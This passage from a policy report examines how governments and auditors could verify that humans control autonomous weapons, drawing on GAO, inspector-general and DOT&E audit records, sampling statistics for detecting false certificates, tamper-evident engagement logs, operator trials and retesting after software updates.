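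No international body approves these reviews, and governments don't have to publish them. Supporters value them because military lawyers can see classified designs and object before a weapon reaches the troops. But lawyers usually depend on facts from the people developing the weapon. If the Army passed on the manufacturer's false two-second figure for calling off an attack, even a careful lawyer could approve the munition. After a software update, soldiers may also be using a version the lawyer didn't review.

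Countries could exchange their methods or publish summaries without revealing how a weapon works. That would show whether a government had a serious process, but not whether the test results behind a particular review were true.

### Agreements between states

In November 2026, the UN arms conference in Geneva decided to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons, though without a treaty mandate. The same month, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping reportedly reached an understanding on human involvement. Without inspections or shared records, governments that make such agreements can only take each other's word that they are complying.

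Autonomy is unusually difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but two drones that look identical may differ only in their software, and a technician could install the autonomous version after the inspectors leave. Governments would also be reluctant to show rivals the code, since it could reveal how to deceive the weapon.

Opponents of binding rules can argue that a country that obeyed them might lose to one that cheated. A strong example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program after joining it. Supporters can point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors and lets members request an inspection of another member's territory. They can also argue that even an unverified rule gives honest officers grounds to refuse an unlawful order and gives allies a standard to invoke.

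Arms-control researchers have proposed using sealed records to check human control without opening every weapon. After each attack, a military would store the sensor data and the operator's decision, compute a short digital fingerprint of the file and deposit only the fingerprint with an international body. If another country later disputed the attack, inspectors could ask for the file and recompute the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had altered the file since the deposit, but not that the operator had looked at the target before approving it. Inspectors could also miss an attack if the military had deposited no fingerprint for it.

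## What the cases show and what verification would need

Auditors, testers and accident investigators have checked many kinds of official statements about weapons, but some statements were much easier to check than others. Many checks came too late to catch problems before the weapons were fielded.

| Statement | Measurable? | Who checked | Before fielding? | Share that fell short | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
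| Intelligence systems can exchange data (2003) | Yes | GAO | Mostly not | 24 of 26 had no certificate | Plans made, but still only two certified |
| Navy programs are ready for operational testing (2015) | Mostly | DoD OIG | No, after the production decisions | 4 of 9 lacked required waivers | New rules promised, result unknown |
| Over-budget programs are necessary and under control (1997–2009) | Cost yes, necessity no | GAO | Sometimes | 18 of 47 breached cost limits again | Department rarely refused to recertify |
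| Contractors protect sensitive data (2019) | Yes | DoD OIG | Not applicable | 9 of 9 | Two recommendations still open |
| MORSECORP's cybersecurity score (2021) | Yes | A consultant | Not applicable | The only score checked | After 11 months |
| Weapons are ready for operational testing (2016–2024) | Mostly | DOT&E | Usually before full production | 78 of 167 not fully effective | Varied |
| The civilian harm plan is on course (2026) | Partly | DoD OIG | Not applicable | 11 of 11 objectives incomplete | No |
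| People control Patriot's fire (2003) | Not as defined | Accident investigators | No | No sample | Partly |
| Autonomous weapons satisfy Directive 3000.09 | Partly | No public audit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The shares measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. GAO counted missing certificates and the Navy's auditors counted missing waivers. DOT&E counted weapons that were not fully effective, which can happen even if the program office believed its weapon was ready for the test.

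Claims of correction also need careful reading, because the DoD Office of Inspector General calls a recommendation "resolved" once officials agree to act, and "closed" only after auditors have verified the result. When it published its 2019 audit of contractors' cybersecurity, it had closed four of 49 recommendations. It now lists two as open, one of them a policy change that the department's chief information officer had rejected. This is one of the better records of correction in the table.

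An audit can come years after the decision it checks. In August 2023, the Navy declared the Triton, an unmanned surveillance aircraft, ready for initial operations, before its operational test and despite known deficiencies. According to Breaking Defense's *MQ-4C Triton green-lit for initial operations despite ‘open deficiencies’* (2025), the inspector general's audit came out two years later, when the Navy had received 20 of the 27 planned aircraft. The Navy had already spent $83.1 million upgrading two of them and would have to spend more. It had considered the aircraft useful despite the deficiencies, so its decision was closer to a waiver than to a false certification.

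### Why the shares are not a general failure rate

Auditors often choose programs because they suspect a problem. Suppose the department has issued 100 certificates and ten are false. If tips lead auditors to check ten certificates and five of those are false, they would report a failure rate of 50 percent, although the rate across all 100 is 10 percent. DOT&E's figures may have a similar bias, because its oversight list includes a disproportionate share of major programs, which could be more difficult than the rest.

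The Navy audit avoided this problem by covering all the programs from a two-year period, but there were only nine programs. Even if they were typical of Navy programs in other years, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share with missing waivers would run from about 14 to 79 percent.

Undetected cases, by contrast, make self-certification look more reliable than it is. The Navy's fingerprint system seemed to work until testers used real prints, so an auditor who trusted the earlier test would have counted its certificate as sound.

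### The chance of finding a false certificate

Even a random check can easily miss false certificates. Suppose the department has issued 20 human-control certificates, two of them false, and an inspector picks five at random to check. Of the 15,504 possible samples, 8,568 contain only accurate certificates, so the inspector has a 55 percent chance of missing both false ones.

Drawing a false certificate is not the same as recognising it. If the inspector recognises each one 70 percent of the time, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 32 percent:

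| False certificates drawn | Chance of drawing this many | Chance of recognising at least one | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39.5% | 70% | 27.6% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 91% | 4.8% |

A report of no false certificates is therefore only weak reassurance, because an inspector would find none about 68 percent of the time even if one certificate in ten were false. In this example, a larger sample helps more than an inspector who is better at recognizing false certificates. Doubling the sample to ten raises the chance of detection to 58 percent, while improving recognition from 70 to 95 percent raises it to only 43 percent.

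### Financial statements: an assertion tested every year

The department's financial statements are a useful contrast, because auditors test them every year and have far more staff. In November 2026 the department failed its audit for the ninth year in a row, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). Fourteen of its 25 separately audited entities passed, up from 11 the year before, and those 14 hold 56 percent of the department's assets.

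DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026) reports that the department could not supply enough reliable evidence for an opinion. The department therefore failed the audit without auditors proving its accounts wrong. An inspector who finds no record of who approved a strike should likewise conclude that there is not enough evidence to accept the certificate of human control or to call it false.

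More than 1,600 auditors supported the 2025 audit. They issued 2,485 findings, of which 1,911, or 77 percent, repeated earlier ones. They had reissued 622 findings seven times, and the department had no date for fixing 929 findings. The department still could not put a value on the F-35 program's spare parts and equipment. The auditors were good at finding problems, but the department was slow to correct them, partly because it relies on some 149 financial systems, many of them outdated.

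The audits have still done some good. The number of findings fell by 427 in a year, and in GAO testimony to Congress, *DOD Financial Management*, Khan (2026) credited the audits with savings and better records of what the department owns.

Auditors make mistakes too. In December 2013 the inspector general's office gave the Marine Corps a clean opinion on its spending for fiscal year 2012. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2015) found that the office had not gathered enough evidence to support it. The audit team had concluded that it could not give an opinion, but its managers decided that the Marine Corps had "earned" a clean one, and they did not explain why in the audit files.

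The office withdrew the opinion in March 2015, four months before GAO published its report, and gave a different reason. Its head of auditing, Blair (2015), explained in *Withdrawal of DoD Inspector General Report No. DODIG-2014-028* that Treasury accounts for unmatched transactions had turned out to contain some from the Marine Corps, and that nobody could establish how many. The office disputed many of GAO's findings, but it adopted a procedure for settling disagreements between audit teams and managers.

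The Marine Corps has received a clean opinion for every year since fiscal 2023, although its internal controls still have serious weaknesses. Its auditors checked assets and transactions directly instead of relying on those controls. The department hopes to pass the same way by the end of 2028, but Khan warned that it would not prioritise fixing its key controls for at least the next two years.

An audit of human control could go wrong in a similar way if it examined only past strikes or only training. Inspectors need to check both whether soldiers properly approved last year's strikes and whether the training is good enough to prepare next year's operators.

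### A testable definition

Inspectors of human control need criteria as definite as the Navy's 20 for test readiness. For the loitering munition, the Army could commit to a requirement that trained operators stop at least 90 percent of the wrong attacks the software recommends and have at least 20 seconds to decide. This requirement should cover the weapon's real missions, unlike the P-8A's main requirements.

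Writing such a requirement takes little besides staff time. The number can differ between weapons and missions, which answers the strongest objection, that no single number suits every situation. But the owner must commit to the number before seeing the test results, and DOT&E must approve it. Otherwise, a program office could choose a threshold that its weapon has already met.

Knowing that operators need 20 seconds could help an enemy. The department could share the number with the defense committees and publish only whether the weapon met it.

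### Operator trials

The Patriot shootdowns showed that a certificate of human control needs trials with ordinary crews and planted errors. The trials must also be realistic. Gilmore, then director of DOT&E, made this point about weapons in general in the *FY 2015 Annual Report*.

Strict requirements make such trials expensive. If operators stop all 59 wrong attacks in a trial, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that operators would miss fewer than 5 percent of similar ones. To claim fewer than 1 percent with the same confidence, testers would need 299 successes without a miss. If one recommendation in 50 is a planted error, operators would have to judge about 15,000 recommendations to encounter 299 errors. The Army could reduce the cost by collecting much of this data during normal simulator training.

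The detailed results would have to stay secret, because an enemy could learn from them which decoys fool American crews. Crews in a simulator also do not fear for their lives, so a good result should not be relied on too heavily. The lack of danger makes a bad result more worrying, because a crew that fails to notice a bus in a quiet simulator is unlikely to do better under fire.

### Tamper-evident engagement logs

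Anyone inspecting a strike like the one in Minab would need a log of the software's recommendations and the operator's decisions. The recording software can add a digital fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. An outside office such as GAO should regularly receive the latest fingerprint, so that nobody can secretly rewrite the log and recalculate all the fingerprints.

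Inspectors could look for unlogged attacks by comparing the logs with ammunition records. If a unit's stock fell by 50 munitions, but the logs and other records account for only 46, four are unexplained. This comparison would be weak at present because DoW OIG lists the records of operating supplies, including ammunition, among the department's serious accounting weaknesses.

Storing the data is easy, but transmitting it may be difficult. A loitering munition destroys its own recorder when it explodes, so it has to send its data beforehand, over a link that an enemy may be jamming. The control station could at least keep the operator's side of the record. Because the logs would contain images and locations, the military would have to keep them classified and release only the fingerprints.

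Reading thousands of logs would also take time. The department's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, told Reuters that AI lets financial auditors test more data, and similar tools could flag approvals made in under two seconds. But The Straits Times reports that one supplier of the department's financial tools is Palantir, which also makes Maven. Inspectors shouldn't depend on a company's software to judge how soldiers use its targeting system.

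The most serious objection is that a log can't prove that the operator exercised judgment. Inspectors can partly overcome this by comparing the operator's speed and choices in combat with the same operator's results in trials with planted errors.

### A full list of systems and waivers

Inspectors can't draw a fair sample of weapons from an incomplete list, and auditors have found gaps in the department's lists of systems, contractors and AI projects. A list for verifying human control should include every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, its software version, its approval, exemption or waiver, and the name of the official who signed that document.

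Verification must also cover weapons already in service. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* reported that a 2020 rule on verifying contractors' cybersecurity applied only to new and extended contracts. A rule on human control with the same limit could leave older weapons unchecked for decades.

Keeping the list up to date would be mostly clerical work. Secrecy is a much bigger problem, because a file describing every autonomous weapon would be extremely valuable to a foreign spy. The department could keep the most sensitive programs on separate lists, give a few cleared inspectors access to each list, and publish only the totals.

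Program offices might still keep weapons off the list by classifying them as experiments, so inspectors would have to compare the list with purchase contracts and the equipment they find in the field.

### Retesting after software changes

A certificate for the munition should apply only to the software version that crews tested, because an update can break functions that worked before, as happened on the F-35. Testers could record a digital fingerprint of that version, and inspectors could compare it with the software on munitions in the field.

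The strongest objection is that crew trials are too slow. If engineers update the munition every two weeks to overcome new jamming, a three-week trial would always be out of date. Most updates could instead go through automatic tests on a fixed collection of recorded scenes, which might take a few hours. A new crew trial would be necessary only if the update changed target recognition, the display or the command to call off an attack, or if the automatic test results became clearly worse.

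Testers would have to hide some test scenes from the manufacturer, because its engineers could otherwise tune the software to pass. They would also have to replace old scenes as the enemy adapts, which would probably be the largest continuing cost. The scenes and the software would be secret, but government testers already handle secret material. In an emergency, a commander could use an untested update under a waiver that expires after, say, 30 days.

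### A checker with access and protected independence

Government assessors already use three levels of confidence when they evaluate contractors' cybersecurity (DIBCAC, 2020). A contractor's self-assessment gives basic confidence, a review of its documents gives medium confidence, and watching its staff demonstrate the controls gives high confidence. Human-control certificates could carry similar labels. The colonel's signature would give basic confidence, the training records medium, and watching crews call off attacks high.

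Inspectors need access to reach the highest level, and officials have sometimes denied them that access, as they did with the tracking tool for the civilian harm plan. Congress could require officials to report every refusal to the defense committees and explain it in writing. Inspectors also need enough staff to use the access they get, and DOT&E is already short of staff.

The department's best argument against such access is that inspectors could expose an operation or distract the people running it. Inspectors with security clearances could avoid most of these problems by examining strikes a few months later. For the rare operation that is still sensitive by then, the Secretary of Defense could delay the inspection but not cancel it.

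The inspector general's office was organisationally independent of the Marine Corps, but the office's managers overruled their own auditors. A second body should therefore recheck some of the verifier's work, as GAO did when it repeated parts of the Marine Corps audit.

The officials under inspection also need a fair chance to reply. After Navy officials commented on a draft of the last 2015 audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General deleted a comparison based on a policy the Navy had never issued, and gave the manager of the satellite terminal credit for delaying production. The Navy complained that it had only three days to review an early draft.

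### Random sampling

Choosing which certificates to audit by random draw would prevent an inspector general from quietly avoiding an awkward one. Dropping an audit after announcing it is at least visible. In May 2026, for example, the DoW OIG published a notice ending its audit of a submarine overhaul contract, about three months after announcing the audit.

Random sampling would also make better use of data the department already collects. Under a contract clause published by the Defense Acquisition Regulations System (2022), the department enters government assessors' scores in the same database as contractors' own scores, so it could easily compare the two for a random sample of companies. One reason to do so is a CyberSheath survey, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, in which self-assessed scores reached a record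 high while confidence in their accuracy fell by 24 percentage points.

The main drawback of random audits is that inspectors would spend time on certificates that turn out to be sound. Critics can reasonably argue that following tips would uncover more problems per audit. The inspector general could do both, for example with six audits a year based on suspicion and four chosen at random. If the 20 random audits conducted over five years found no false certificates, inspectors could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 14 percent of certificates were false, assuming that they recognise every false certificate they examine.

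That is a modest assurance for five years of work. The Congressional Research Service notes that financial auditors also examine only a fraction of the records, because checking them all would cost too much, and that an audit can't rule out fraud. The regular sample would also have to exclude some secret programs. The department could publish how many it had excluded and let inspectors with special clearance sample them separately.

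### Consequences for false certificates

A department official who signs a false certificate faces no lawsuit like MORSECORP's and has a good chance of escaping detection. In the example with 20 certificates, an inspector has a 25 percent chance of drawing any particular false certificate and a 70 percent chance of then recognising it as false. The official who signed it therefore has a 17.5 percent chance of being caught, and a mild reprimand is unlikely to be much of a deterrent.

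It would be better to separate the consequences for the weapon from those for the official who certified it, because severe punishment for every mistake would lead officials to hide errors or refuse to sign anything. A false certificate would suspend the weapon's approval until it passed a new test, regardless of who was at fault. The official would face discipline only for knowingly signing a false certificate, ignoring obvious warnings, or failing to correct the certificate after learning it was false. Admitting a gap and requesting a waiver would lead to neither suspension nor discipline.

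To discipline the right people after an incident like the second Patriot shootdown, investigators should ask what the officer on duty did, and also who approved the training and on what evidence.

The strongest objection to suspending a weapon is that soldiers may need it to survive. A short-term waiver, reported to Congress, could let a senior commander keep using it. Few people would hear about a suspension or punishment in a secret program, which would weaken the deterrent. The department could at least publish how many approvals it suspends and how many officials it disciplines each year.

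### Checks before fielding and in use

Trials before fielding can show what operators are capable of, but not what they will do after weeks of combat. Inspectors would have to check each requirement at both stages:

| Requirement | Before fielding | Only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Testable definition | Whether the owner set the threshold before the test | Whether real missions leave as much time as the threshold assumes |
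| Operator trials | How often crews stop planted errors | How often the software is wrong in combat |
| Engagement logs | Whether the recorder works and reveals tampering | Whether every attack has a log |
| List of systems and waivers | Whether it matches purchase contracts | Whether units have modified weapons or use unlisted ones |
| Retesting | Whether crews tried the version due for release | Whether units have installed that version |
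| Checker with access | Whether inspectors have clearances and legal rights | Whether officials hand over records of real strikes |
| Random sampling | Whether the evidence supports the sampled certificates | Whether sampled strikes followed the approved procedure |
| Consequences | Whether the rules are clear | Whether anyone applies them |

Inspectors should return soon after a weapon's first combat use, for example after three months or the first 100 attacks. But Patriot shot down the Tornado in the opening days of the invasion of Iraq, before such an inspection could have happened. The trials before fielding are therefore the most important check on weapons that soldiers may use heavily from the first day of a war.
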